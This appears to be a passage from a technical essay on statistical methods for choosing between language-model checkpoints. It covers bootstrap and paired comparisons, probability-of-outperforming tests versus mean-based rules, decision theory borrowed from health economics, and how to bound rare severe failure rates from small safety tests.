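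The same is probably true of neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose their true gaps in accuracy are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. A measured lead of 2 points with a standard error of 2.87 then gives a posterior probability of only 0.59 that A is more accurate.

A developer choosing between two saved checkpoints would naturally use the posterior probability, because it concerns the checkpoints' true averages. But it doesn't show how large the difference is. In Wang's example, two models have a 60% and a 61% chance of getting each of 100 true-or-false questions right. With enough repeated answers, we can be almost certain that the second model is better on these questions, yet its response-level probability of winning is only 0.505. Wang concludes that significance has to come with a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

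### The bootstrap

On the capability test, the bootstrap works as follows.

1. Draw 500 results at random from A's 500, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some results appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same for B.
3. Record which checkpoint has the higher accuracy in these resampled tests.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often each checkpoint leads.

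In the running example, A leads in about 74.6% of the resampled tests, B leads in 23.2%, and they tie in 2.2%. Splitting the ties evenly gives A a probability of 0.757, the same as the posterior probability with a flat prior. If the developer counts only strict wins, A narrowly misses a threshold of 0.75.

The probability that A would win again if the test were repeated is 0.69, not 0.76. The bootstrap imitates repeating the test, but it treats the observed lead of 2 points as the true lead. It therefore accounts for sampling error in the repeated test but not in the observed lead.

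For a plain average over many questions, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary, because the standard error formula already gives the answer. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated scores or sampling schemes, but it is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and known true accuracies, and found that both bootstrap intervals and intervals from the usual standard error were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Simple Bayesian intervals did much better.

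### Testing both checkpoints on the same questions

If A and B answer the same 500 questions, the questions that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. Let $W_A$ be the number that only A gets right and $W_B$ the number that only B gets right. Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test, which asks how often a fair coin would produce such a lopsided split, both lead to approximately

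$$z = \frac{W_A - W_B}{\sqrt{W_A + W_B}}.$$

The posterior probability with a flat prior is then about Φ(z). A always leads by 10 questions, but the number of disagreements can vary. If the checkpoints' answers were unrelated, we would expect the disagreements to split about 108 to 98 in A's favor, which gives a probability of 0.76, the same as with separate questions. A split of 57 to 47 gives 0.84, and a split of 20 to 10 gives 0.97. The accuracies are 72% and 70% in all three cases, so a developer who keeps only the averages can't tell these cases apart.

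To use the bootstrap here, the developer has to resample questions and keep both checkpoints' results on each question together. Resampling the two sets of results separately loses the benefit of pairing.

Wang measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as that of one model's score. For A and B, the standard error of the gap would then be 2.0 points instead of 2.87, which corresponds to the 0.84 above. Pairing would help more if two checkpoints from the same run agree more often than two unrelated models, which they may.

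Pairing two models' scores question by question cancels out the shared difficulty of the questions. Most of the remaining noise usually comes from random decoding, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

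Wang also applied the bootstrap to two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One run led at every step, but an unpaired bootstrap often reversed the order. A paired bootstrap gave a z-score of 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. That average is evidence about the training runs, so a developer choosing a single checkpoint would have to average repeated answers from that checkpoint instead.

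Lowering the temperature also makes answers less random, but Miller advises against doing it to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, moving to temperature 0 removes the decoding noise but triples the variance from the choice of questions. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour being tested.

Pairing usually raises the posterior and re-run probabilities for the checkpoint that is ahead. The response-level probability stays at 0.51 for right-or-wrong answers with ties split, but it can change a great deal for graded scores. Suppose B's scores on ten prompts are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and A scores half a point higher on each. The probability that A wins is 1 if both respond to the same prompt, but only 0.55 if their prompts are drawn separately.

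### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, proposed the probability rule as a test for machine-learning research. They wanted to know whether one training procedure is better than another, so their probability is a re-run probability in which each repeat includes training. They define it as the share of paired runs in which procedure A scores higher than procedure B:

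$$\Pr(A > B) = \frac{\text{number of paired runs that A wins}}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of pairs. Both runs in a pair use the same split of the data and, where possible, the same random seeds.

They began by measuring how much results vary on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in photographs, detecting the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they trained 200 models, changing only that source. The choice of data caused the most variation. The random starting weights, which researchers vary most often, generally caused less than half as much variance.

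Ideally, each run would also include a fresh search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. A hundred such runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours when all the runs reused the settings from a single search. Reusing the settings gives a biased estimate, but varying everything else at random brought it closer to the estimate from fresh searches.

To pass their test, A has to meet two conditions on a confidence interval for the probability that it wins, which the researcher gets by bootstrapping the pairs of runs. The lower end has to be above 0.5, so that luck alone is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end has to be above a threshold γ, so that the improvement could be large enough to matter. They recommend γ = 0.75, which separated ordinary fluctuations from published improvements on all five tasks. At that threshold, 29 pairs of runs are enough to keep the false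 positive and false negative rates at 5% each, compared with more than 700 at a threshold of 0.55.

They compared decision rules by simulating scores with the noise levels they had measured, varying the true probability that A wins from 0.4 to 1. A false positive means declaring A better when it is not, and a false negative means missing an improvement when the true probability is above 0.75.

| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
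|---|---|---|
| Single run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability test, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The probability test had similar error rates with the method that uses fewer resources. On these figures, the test looks far better than comparing averages, which missed nine in ten improvements.

### How much of the advantage comes from the threshold

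The rules in this comparison were not looking for improvements of the same size. The average rule declared A better only if its mean score was at least 1.9952σ higher, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. Bouthillier and colleagues chose this number to match the average size of published improvements. The simulated noise was Gaussian, so if A's true lead is 1.9952σ, the probability that A wins a pair of independent runs is

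$$\Phi(1.9952/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92.$$

A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of only 0.95σ, less than half the lead the average rule requires. The simulation counted every true probability above 0.75 as an improvement worth finding. The average rule's threshold excludes improvements between 0.75 and 0.92 by design, so nearly all of them were counted as false negatives.

Suppose the true probability is 0.85, which corresponds to a lead of 1.47σ. The average lead over 50 independent pairs of runs has a standard error of 0.2σ, so it exceeds 1.9952σ only about 0.4% of the time. If we lower the required lead to 0.95σ, to match the probability test, the average rule detects the improvement more than 99% of the time.

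The probability test is also more lenient than its threshold suggests, because only the upper end of the confidence interval has to exceed 0.75. If A wins 33 of 50 pairs, the estimated probability is 0.66 and the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.79, so A passes.

Much of the reported advantage therefore comes from a looser threshold. With equal Gaussian noise on both checkpoints, the probability that A wins depends only on its average lead divided by σ. Any threshold on the probability then has an equivalent threshold on the average lead, and the average makes better use of the data because it includes the size of each win. So this simulation could not have shown that probabilities are better than means in general.

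Bouthillier and colleagues partly agree, since they describe the threshold as the main problem with comparing averages and note that a t-test solves it by adjusting the threshold to the noise. They also vary the thresholds together in an appendix, but the error rates above come from unmatched thresholds. Their results still support the narrower claim that a fixed lead of, say, 1 point can be convincing on one benchmark and meaningless on a noisier one, and that the probability test adjusts for this automatically.

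The test is also meant for comparing training algorithms, whereas a developer choosing between checkpoints is comparing trained models. Bouthillier and colleagues state that their framework does not apply when the models are given and only the test data can vary. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) make the same distinction in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* and say that comparing trained models may be enough for decisions about deployment. A developer could still apply a threshold of 0.75 to two fixed checkpoints, but the error rates from the 2021 simulation would not apply.

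### Recent work on error bars

Since 2025, several papers have proposed posterior probabilities for comparing language models, but they don't all include the same sources of noise. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) has each model answer every question many times and computes the probability that the observed ranking is correct. It treats the questions as fixed, so the only noise it counts is from random decoding. With enough answers, this probability approaches 1 even on a mathematics contest with a few dozen problems, where a different set of problems might reverse the ranking. This calculation is right if the developer cares about exactly those problems, but it overstates the evidence about mathematical ability in general.

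Hariri and colleagues also advise against declaring a winner when the two models' credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) overlap. This rule is strict, because two 95% intervals of equal width separate only when the posterior probability that the leader is better reaches about 0.997. For close rankings, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) suggests instead reporting the posterior probability for each pair of models.

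Bowyer and colleagues' work matters most for small tests and for rates near 0 or 100%, such as A's failure rate. On A and B's 500 capability questions, their Bayesian method gives the same result as the Gaussian formula.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models ranks higher are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for this kind of analysis and notes that all of its methods are decades old. The library takes a table with one row per item, so a developer using it has to save each checkpoint's result on every question.

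The usual standard error may also leave out a large part of the noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If the standard error of the gap between A and B were too small by that much, correcting it would lower the posterior probability that A is more accurate from 0.76 to between 0.61 and 0.66, well below the threshold. The correction may be smaller, because some errors, such as those from the wording of a prompt, can affect both checkpoints equally and cancel out.

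A developer can check whether the error bars leave out some of the noise by evaluating the same checkpoint twice and comparing the results as if they came from two different models. If the method often finds a clear winner, its error bars are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind.

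## When the probability rule and the mean rule choose differently

In the running example, checkpoint A has the better average on both capability and safety, yet at a threshold of 0.75 the joint rule selects neither checkpoint. Mean-based and probability-based rules give different results for several reasons, some unrelated to noise. We can separate these reasons by comparing three rules: a composite score, Pareto dominance on means, and probabilistic dominance in its joint or per-metric form.

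A composite score and Pareto dominance on means can disagree only when there is a trade-off, with each checkpoint having the better mean on at least one metric. If Pareto dominance on means disagrees with probabilistic dominance, the only possible cause is how the results vary around their means. Comparing a composite directly with probabilistic dominance mixes these two kinds of disagreement. With a single metric there are no trade-offs, so any disagreement comes from the variation.

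### When the two rules agree

Let Δ be A's result minus B's on one metric. The mean rule selects A if the average of Δ is above zero. The probability rule with a threshold of one half selects A if Δ is above zero more than half the time.

These conditions are equivalent if Δ has a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, such as a bell curve. Δ is then above its mean half the time. If the mean is positive, A wins in those cases and also when Δ falls between zero and the mean, so A wins more than half the time. If the mean is negative, the same argument applies to B.

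Health economists have had a similar dispute about medical treatments. Willan (2001) proposed judging a new treatment by the probability that a patient gets a larger net benefit from it than from the standard one. Net benefit is the value of the health gained minus the cost. O'Hagan and Stevens (2002), in *The probability of cost-effectiveness*, replied that the decision should rest on the mean, but agreed that the two measures can't conflict when the difference in net benefit is symmetric. In their examples, 90.3% of patients do better with a mean gain of 1.3, and 24.2% do better with a mean loss of 0.7.

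The two rules can still agree when A's variance is much larger than B's. If their results are independent and each is symmetric, Δ is symmetric too. Δ can also be symmetric when the results are skewed. If A's scores have the same skewed distribution as B's, but shifted up by a point, and the scores are independent, the skew cancels when we subtract one from the other.

The two rules also agree when single answers are scored right or wrong and a tie counts as half a win for each checkpoint, because A's probability of winning then exceeds one half exactly when A is more accurate.

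In general, the probability rule follows the median of Δ:

$$\Pr(\Delta > 0) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \text{median}(\Delta) > 0.$$

The probability rule can disagree with a comparison of medians. Suppose A's scores are 1, 5 and 6 and B's are 2, 4 and 9. A has the higher median, 5 against 4, but wins only four of the nine possible pairs.

### Higher thresholds

A threshold above one half requires a larger lead. With Gaussian noise, A wins if

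$$\mu_A - \mu_B \ge z_\gamma \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2},$$

where $z_\gamma$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share γ of the probability below it. If each checkpoint's score has a standard error of 2 points, A needs a lead of 1.9 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 4.7 points at 0.95. At the 0.7 that Khosravi and colleagues used, 1.5 points would be enough.

On one metric with symmetric noise, a higher threshold can prevent the probability rule from choosing a checkpoint, but it can't make the rule choose the one with the lower mean. With several metrics, the per-metric rule can choose a checkpoint that has a lower mean on one of them, because it treats an undecided metric as a draw. Suppose A leads by 2.5 points on capability and trails by 1.5 points on safety, and each score again has a standard error of 2 points. A is more capable with probability 0.81, and B is safer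 with probability 0.70.

| Threshold | Capability | Safety | Per-metric verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | A | B | incomparable |
| 0.75 | A | draw | A |
| 0.85 | draw | draw | neither |

Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 makes the rule select A, although a higher threshold is meant to make selection more cautious. Pareto dominance on means leaves the pair incomparable, and the joint rule selects neither checkpoint. A composite score with three quarters of the weight on safety selects B, which leads by half a point.

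Cost-minimisation analysis in medicine raises a closely similar problem. If a trial found no statistically significant difference in how well two treatments worked, analysts would treat them as equally effective and recommend the cheaper one. Dakin and Wordsworth's *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited* gives an example from a Scottish infertility trial. Insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than no treatment, with a p-value of 0.09, and cost £5,604 per extra birth. Survey estimates of the value of a birth were £10,000 or more, so insemination was the better choice on expected value. Cost-minimisation would have ignored the six extra births and recommended no treatment.

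Cost-minimisation would also have hidden the value of more research. When Dakin and Wordsworth valued a birth at £10,000, removing all the uncertainty was worth up to £11.4 million across the patients affected. Under cost-minimisation, further evidence appeared worth almost nothing, because insemination was clearly more expensive. The per-metric rule has the same weakness whenever it counts an uncertain safety loss as a draw.

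### Unequal noise and a shared baseline

Unequal noise does matter if the developer ranks several checkpoints by their chance of beating a common baseline, such as the model now in use. Suppose the baseline's score is known exactly. Checkpoint C leads it by 3 points with a standard deviation of 4, and checkpoint D leads it by 2 points with a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian noise,

$$\Pr(\text{C beats the baseline}) = \Phi(3/4) \approx 0.77, \qquad \Pr(\text{D beats the baseline}) = \Phi(2/1) \approx 0.98.$$

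C has the better mean score, but D has the higher probability of beating the baseline. If their errors are independent, C beats D with probability 0.60. The probability rule therefore selects D when the developer compares each checkpoint with the baseline, but C when the developer compares the two directly.

Ranking checkpoints by their chance of beating a baseline favours noisier checkpoints when their means are below the baseline, so the rule is not necessarily cautious. If C trailed by 3 points and D by 2, with their standard deviations unchanged, C would have a 0.23 chance of beating the baseline and D only 0.02. The rule would rank C first, although C is worse on average and less predictable.

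The right response to the first case, where both checkpoints lead, depends on the source of the noise. If C's standard deviation is larger because C answered fewer questions, its lead is less trustworthy. Suppose true leads over the baseline are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining this prior with the results gives an expected lead of 0.6 points for C and 1.6 for D. These posterior means rank the checkpoints in the same order as the probabilities. The raw averages were misleading because they did not account for the amount of evidence behind each lead.

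If the standard deviations instead describe how much quality varies from one response to the next, more testing won't remove them. A developer who prefers D is then giving up some average quality for consistency. That may be reasonable, but it is better to make this preference explicit. Some optimisation methods do so by treating the variance as an extra metric. Khosravi and colleagues object that these methods can keep a candidate with a much worse mean because its variance is slightly lower.

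### Skewed differences

With a skewed difference, the two rules can select opposite checkpoints even on a single metric. Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B on nine prompts out of ten and 20 points lower on the tenth. A wins with probability 0.9, but its average difference is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -1.1.$$

Raising the threshold offers little protection here, since A passes at both 0.75 and 0.9. The probability depends only on how often A wins, but the size of each win or loss also matters, especially for rare and severe failures.

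Either rule can favor an option that the other rejects. In one of O'Hagan and Stevens's skewed examples, the new treatment is better on average by 0.2, but only 41.4% of patients do better on it. Some of those patients gain 2 or more, while no patient loses more than 1. In another, 68.2% of patients do better on the new treatment, but it is worse on average by 1 because a minority does very badly.

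The two rules disagree mostly when the developer compares scores for single responses. In the example with a loss of 20 points, the developer could average the scores over several prompts before comparing the checkpoints.

| Prompts averaged in each comparison | Probability that A's average is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

With up to 20 prompts, a single large loss outweighs all of A's gains, and each added prompt makes such a loss more likely. As the number of prompts grows, the average difference approaches about −1.1, and the probability rule eventually makes the same choice as the mean rule. Some methods rely on this convergence. For example, Budszuhn and colleagues compare bootstrapped averages and say they aim to find the Pareto front of the true means.

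Posterior probabilities can still conflict with posterior means when a checkpoint has had little testing. Suppose A had no failures on 40 harmful requests and B had five on 300. With a uniform prior, A's expected failure rate is 2.4% and B's is 2.0%, so B is safer on average. But A has the lower rate with probability 0.54. Forty clean responses make a very low failure rate plausible but leave a small chance of a high one, which raises A's expected rate.

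Pairing the responses can change the response-level probability but not the mean difference. In an example from O'Hagan and Stevens, one treatment is better than another by one standard deviation on average, but the share of patients who do better on it could be 1, 0.76 or 0.69, depending on the correlation between the two treatments' benefits. At a threshold of 0.75, the treatment with the higher average benefit would pass in the first two cases and fail in the third.

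### Trade-offs between metrics

Suppose checkpoint A leads B by 6 points on capability and trails by 2 on safety. With equal weights, A's composite score is 2 points higher, and A stays ahead as long as safety has less than three quarters of the weight. Neither checkpoint Pareto-dominates the other on mean scores, and this would be true even without noise.

With a standard error of 2 points per score, A is more capable with probability 0.98 and B is safer with probability 0.76. At a threshold of 0.75, both probabilistic rules also leave the choice open. The disagreement comes from how the two scores are weighted, not from using probabilities instead of means. A developer who has chosen weights can calculate the probability that A's true composite is higher than B's. With equal weights and independent errors, that probability is Φ(2/2), or 0.84, so a probability rule applied to the composite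 would also select A.

If the composite is a plain weighted average, a developer can average over responses before or after combining the metrics and get the same result. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, point out that the order generally matters for other composites. Suppose the composite takes the lower of a response's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and half of a checkpoint's responses are fully helpful but harmful while the other half are harmless but useless. The checkpoint averages 0.5 on each metric, so averaging first gives a composite of 0.5. Combining the metrics for each response first gives 0, because no response is both helpful and harmless.

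Tu and colleagues recommend averaging first when the total over many uses matters, and combining first when every use has to go well. A chatbot's helpful answer to one user doesn't make up for a harmful answer to another, so combining first seems more appropriate if each answer needs to be both helpful and harmless.

### The argument for choosing by the mean

*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) gives the best-known argument for ignoring the threshold. As Dakin and Wordsworth summarise it, a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about further research. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* sets out the conditions behind this argument. The argument has three premises when applied to checkpoints.

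1. The value of a checkpoint is linear in its true average, so each extra point is worth the same.
2. The developer has to choose now.
3. Mistakes cost the same in both directions, and it makes no difference which checkpoint is already in use.

If a checkpoint's value rises by $b$ for each point of its true average, the expected advantage of A over B is $b$ times the posterior mean of the gap. The developer should therefore choose the checkpoint with the higher posterior mean, however uncertain its lead. For example, if the gap has a posterior mean of 0.05 points and a standard deviation of 2, A is better with probability only 0.51, but choosing A over B still gains 0.05 points on average.

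For the running example, we can also calculate how much each choice would lose on average by being wrong. Let μ be the expected capability gap, σ its standard deviation and $z = \mu/\sigma$. If the developer chooses A, the expected loss is

$$E[\max(-\Delta, 0)] = \sigma\,\phi(z) - \mu\,\Phi(-z),$$

where Δ is now the true gap and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With a flat prior, μ is 2 points and σ is 2.87, which gives an expected loss of 0.41 points. The expected loss from choosing B is 2.41 points. The difference is always μ, so minimising the expected loss means choosing the higher posterior mean.

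The argument applies to posterior means, which can differ greatly from the measured averages. Under the earlier prior for neighbouring checkpoints, where true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point, A's expected lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.22. The mean rule still selects A, but the choice matters much less.

The first premise is plausible for a model that answers millions of requests, because the expected number of correct answers is the number of requests times the accuracy. O'Hagan and Stevens make this point about a health service, whose total costs and benefits are the per-patient means times the number of patients. They think the mean is just as relevant to a doctor treating one patient, because a high chance of a small gain can come with a small chance of a terrible outcome.

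But value may not rise linearly with accuracy. If a product needs 70% accuracy to be usable, moving from 69% to 71% is worth far more than moving from 75% to 77%. The developer can still compare expected values by assigning a value to each level of accuracy and averaging those values, but comparing mean accuracy is no longer a reliable shortcut.

### A checkpoint already in use

The third premise is doubtful if B is already in use. Replacing it takes work, and B has a record with real users that A lacks. Claxton treats which option is currently in use as irrelevant, but Dakin and Wordsworth note that the costs of adopting a treatment, or of reversing the decision, still matter.

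A threshold is one way to favour the current checkpoint. Suppose a wrong switch always costs $L$ and a right one always gains $G$. Switching is worthwhile if $pG > (1-p)L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

A threshold of 0.75 then means that a wrong switch does three times as much harm as a right one does good. At 0.95, it does 19 times as much. This interpretation assumes that every wrong switch is equally bad, whether the new checkpoint is worse by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

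We can account for the size of a mistake by giving each point lost more weight than each point gained. In the running example, with a flat prior, the expected gain from switching to A is 2.41 points and the expected loss is 0.41. Switching is worthwhile unless a point lost counts more than 5.9 times as much as a point gained. With the narrower prior, this threshold falls to 1.8, so even moderate caution would be a reason to keep B.

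When the main concern is the work of switching, a fixed penalty for switching is more suitable than a probability threshold. If that work is as bad as losing 1 point of accuracy, the developer should switch only if the expected lead exceeds 1 point. With 50,000 questions per checkpoint, an observed lead of 0.5 points would be real with probability 0.96 and would pass even a strict threshold, but it would be too small to justify the work.

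### More testing before the choice

Developers can often postpone the choice, although the second premise rules this out. The blog post itself ends with the point that decision-makers can withhold funds and wait for more evidence.

The expected loss from choosing A is also the most that further testing could be worth. If the developer learned the true gap, they could switch to B whenever A is worse and avoid the whole loss. Health economists call this limit the expected value of perfect information. For capability in the running example, it is 0.41 points with the flat prior and 0.28 with the narrower one.

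A real test is worth less than perfect information. With the narrower prior, another 500 questions per checkpoint would raise the expected accuracy of the final choice by about 0.04 points, and another 5,000 would raise it by about 0.18. The larger test is probably worthwhile if questions are cheap and the model will have many users. A probability of 0.59 isn't enough to judge this, because it doesn't measure the size of the possible loss or the cost of testing.

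A decision maker can also choose now and keep collecting evidence. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (2007) compares adopting a treatment without further evidence, adopting it while running a trial, and delaying adoption until after a trial. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) finds that when adoption is irreversible, delaying for a trial is better than adopting without one if the expected value of the new evidence exceeds its cost, including the benefits patients miss while they wait. If adoption can be reversed at some cost, adopting and testing at the same time may be best, but a high reversal cost makes the evidence less valuable because it is less likely to change the decision.

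If A runs only on the developer's own servers, going back to the old weights may be easy, so releasing A while continuing to test it could make sense. But once the developer has published A's weights, other people can keep using their copies. Going back to the old weights also doesn't undo any harm A has already caused.

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, treat expected value as only the first of seven questions. They also ask about costs that can't be recovered, whether research is worthwhile, and whether that research could continue after approval. NICE, which advises the British health service on treatments, could recommend a treatment only for use in research, even if its expected value was positive.

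Dakin and Wordsworth describe a possible case for this, a trial of nasal steroids in 217 children with glue ear. Steroids cost £347 per extra child cured, so they would look worthwhile to a health service willing to pay £1,000 per cure. But the probability that they increased the chance of a cure was at most 65%, and they looked worse than a placebo when the analysts measured quality of life instead. A developer faces a similar choice when a checkpoint leads on one safety benchmark and trails on another that is supposed to measure the same thing. More questions from the first benchmark wouldn't resolve the conflict, so the developer would need to investigate why the benchmarks disagree.

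### Safety limits

A developer may also have a safety limit that no gain in capability can justify crossing. This violates the first premise, because a composite allows a large enough gain in capability to make up for any loss of safety. Claxton and colleagues recognise a similar limit in medicine, where it may be right to reject a treatment even at a price of zero if its effectiveness or harms are uncertain enough.

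Dominance doesn't show whether a checkpoint meets a safety limit either. If A fails on 5% of harmful requests and B on 8%, the developer may be nearly certain that A is safer, but both are unacceptable if the limit is 1%. To apply the limit, the developer needs the probability that each checkpoint meets it.

In the running example, with a uniform prior, A's expected failure rate is 0.33% and B's is 0.99%, both below a limit of 1%. But the probability that the true rate is below the limit is 0.95 for A and only 0.58 for B. If the developer requires a probability of at least 0.9, A is eligible and B isn't, even if B were 10 points more accurate. B could still qualify after about 230 more responses without a failure. The developer could then choose between the eligible checkpoints by their expected capability, without requiring a minimum probability that one is more capable than the other.

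## Rare and severe failures

A limit on the failure rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the response was a cruel joke or working instructions for a weapon. The worst failures can cause most of the harm yet be so rare that neither checkpoint produces one during testing. Both the mean rule and the probability rule can then select the more dangerous checkpoint.

### What can be heavy-tailed

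A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few extreme cases account for much of the total. A failure rate can't be heavy-tailed in this sense, because it lies between 0 and 1 and every failure adds the same amount to it. In a set of 300 responses, one failure raises the rate by a third of a percentage point, however severe it is. The heavy tail can be in severity, when a few failures cause most of the harm, or in concentration, when a few prompts produce most of the failures.

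Response length is a convenient example because it is easy to count. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) gave random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to ten open models and two commercial ones, and estimated how often the response ran to 20,000 tokens or more. In one set-up, OLMo-3-7B's median response had about 66 tokens, but about 0.4% of its responses reached 20,000. Those few responses add at least 77 tokens to the average, more than the length of the median response. A developer who estimated running costs from typical responses would badly underestimate them.

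The probability of such runaway responses varies widely between models. With prompts from the same source, Phi-4-reasoning passed 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts, while the estimates were 1.3% for GPT-5.4, 0.4% for Qwen3-14B and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the two commercial models at high reasoning settings. Users don't type random strings, so these aren't deployment rates. The estimates also depend heavily on the source of the prompts. Changing it cut Qwen3.8-27B's probability of extreme repetition from 5.0% to 0.09%. A developer can therefore compare two checkpoints' tail probabilities only by estimating both on the same distribution of prompts.

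Harm has no natural unit like the token, so before averaging the severity of failures, a developer has to decide how many mild failures are as bad as one severe failure. This is a value judgement, like choosing the weights in a composite score. The probability rule avoids this judgement only because it ignores the size of each loss.

### One severe failure in 1,000 responses

Suppose checkpoint A causes a loss of 1,000 on one response in 1,000, at random, and no loss on the others, while checkpoint B causes a loss of 0.5 on every response. A's mean loss is 1, twice B's. But A does better than B on 99.9% of responses, so its response-level probability of doing better exceeds any threshold a developer is likely to choose.

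The re-run probability depends on the size of the test. If A has $k$ failures in $n$ responses, its measured mean loss is $1000k/n$, which is below 0.5 only if $k$ is less than $n/2000$. In a test with fewer than 2,000 responses, A therefore wins only if it has no failures.

| Responses per checkpoint | Probability that A has the lower measured mean loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.74 |
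| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

At 300 responses, A falls just short of a threshold of 0.75. At 280 it would have passed, so a developer could make the worse checkpoint win by testing less. From about 700 responses on, B has the higher re-run probability.

A small test is just as misleading for the mean rule. In 74% of tests with 300 responses, A's measured mean loss is 0 and the mean rule selects A. In the rest, it is at least 3.3, more than three times the true value of 1. No single test of this size can give a figure close to the true value, although the measured mean is correct on average over many tests.

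After a clean test, the bootstrap again has no failures to resample, so it gives a probability of 1 that A is better. A Bayesian calculation can do better, but its result depends mostly on assumptions about failures that the test did not observe, including how severe they would be. If the developer sets the severity of a failure at 1,000, A is better than B only if A fails less than once in 2,000 responses. After 300 clean responses, the probability of this is 0.14 with a uniform prior and 0.42 with the Jeffreys prior, so B is more likely to be better with either prior. If the developer set the severity at only 10, A would almost certainly be better.

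A larger test corrects the estimate of the mean, but the response-level probability stays at 0.999. It would stay there even if the rare loss were 10 million, because the probability rule, like the median, gives little weight to outliers.

Discounting outliers helps when they are mistakes. Suppose A is harmless, but the judge misreads one response in 1,000 and assigns it a loss of 1,000. The mean rule would reject A because of the judge's errors, while the probability rule would correctly prefer it. Such errors make up a larger share of flagged responses as real failures become rarer. If one response in 10,000 is truly harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, about ten of every eleven flagged responses are harmless. But if the extreme losses are real, the probability rule discounts the danger the developer was testing for. The scores alone don't show which case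 applies. In a test of 10,000 responses, A would have only about ten with extreme scores, so someone could read them all before choosing a rule.

### What zero observed failures show

If a checkpoint's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

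$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect. With 300 clean responses, the upper limit is about 1%, which means that a checkpoint with a higher failure rate would have had a clean test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 1%.

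In the running example, A had no failures in 300 responses and B had two. The corresponding upper limit on B's true failure rate is about 2.1%. Even if A's true failure rate were 0.67%, the rate measured for B, A would have no failures in 300 responses 13% of the time.

Common safety benchmarks are too small to rule out lower failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 73.1% chance of showing no failures on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and a 59.4% chance on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a similar benchmark. Reducing this chance below 5% takes almost 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight benchmarks reviewed has 2,100. Even with no failures on that benchmark, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.14%. In the example with a loss of 1,000, it would take about 6,000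 responses without a failure to show that A fails less than once in 2,000.

The formula also requires independent responses, but published zeros often don't come from independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results from AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a report on Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader can't use any of these counts as $n$. Some reports give 0% without the number of trials or the rounding rule. Two failures in 500 responses is 0.4%, which rounds to 0% at the nearest whole percent.

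The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how reliably failures are detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a judge notices only 80% of harmful responses and flags none out of 300, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.25%.

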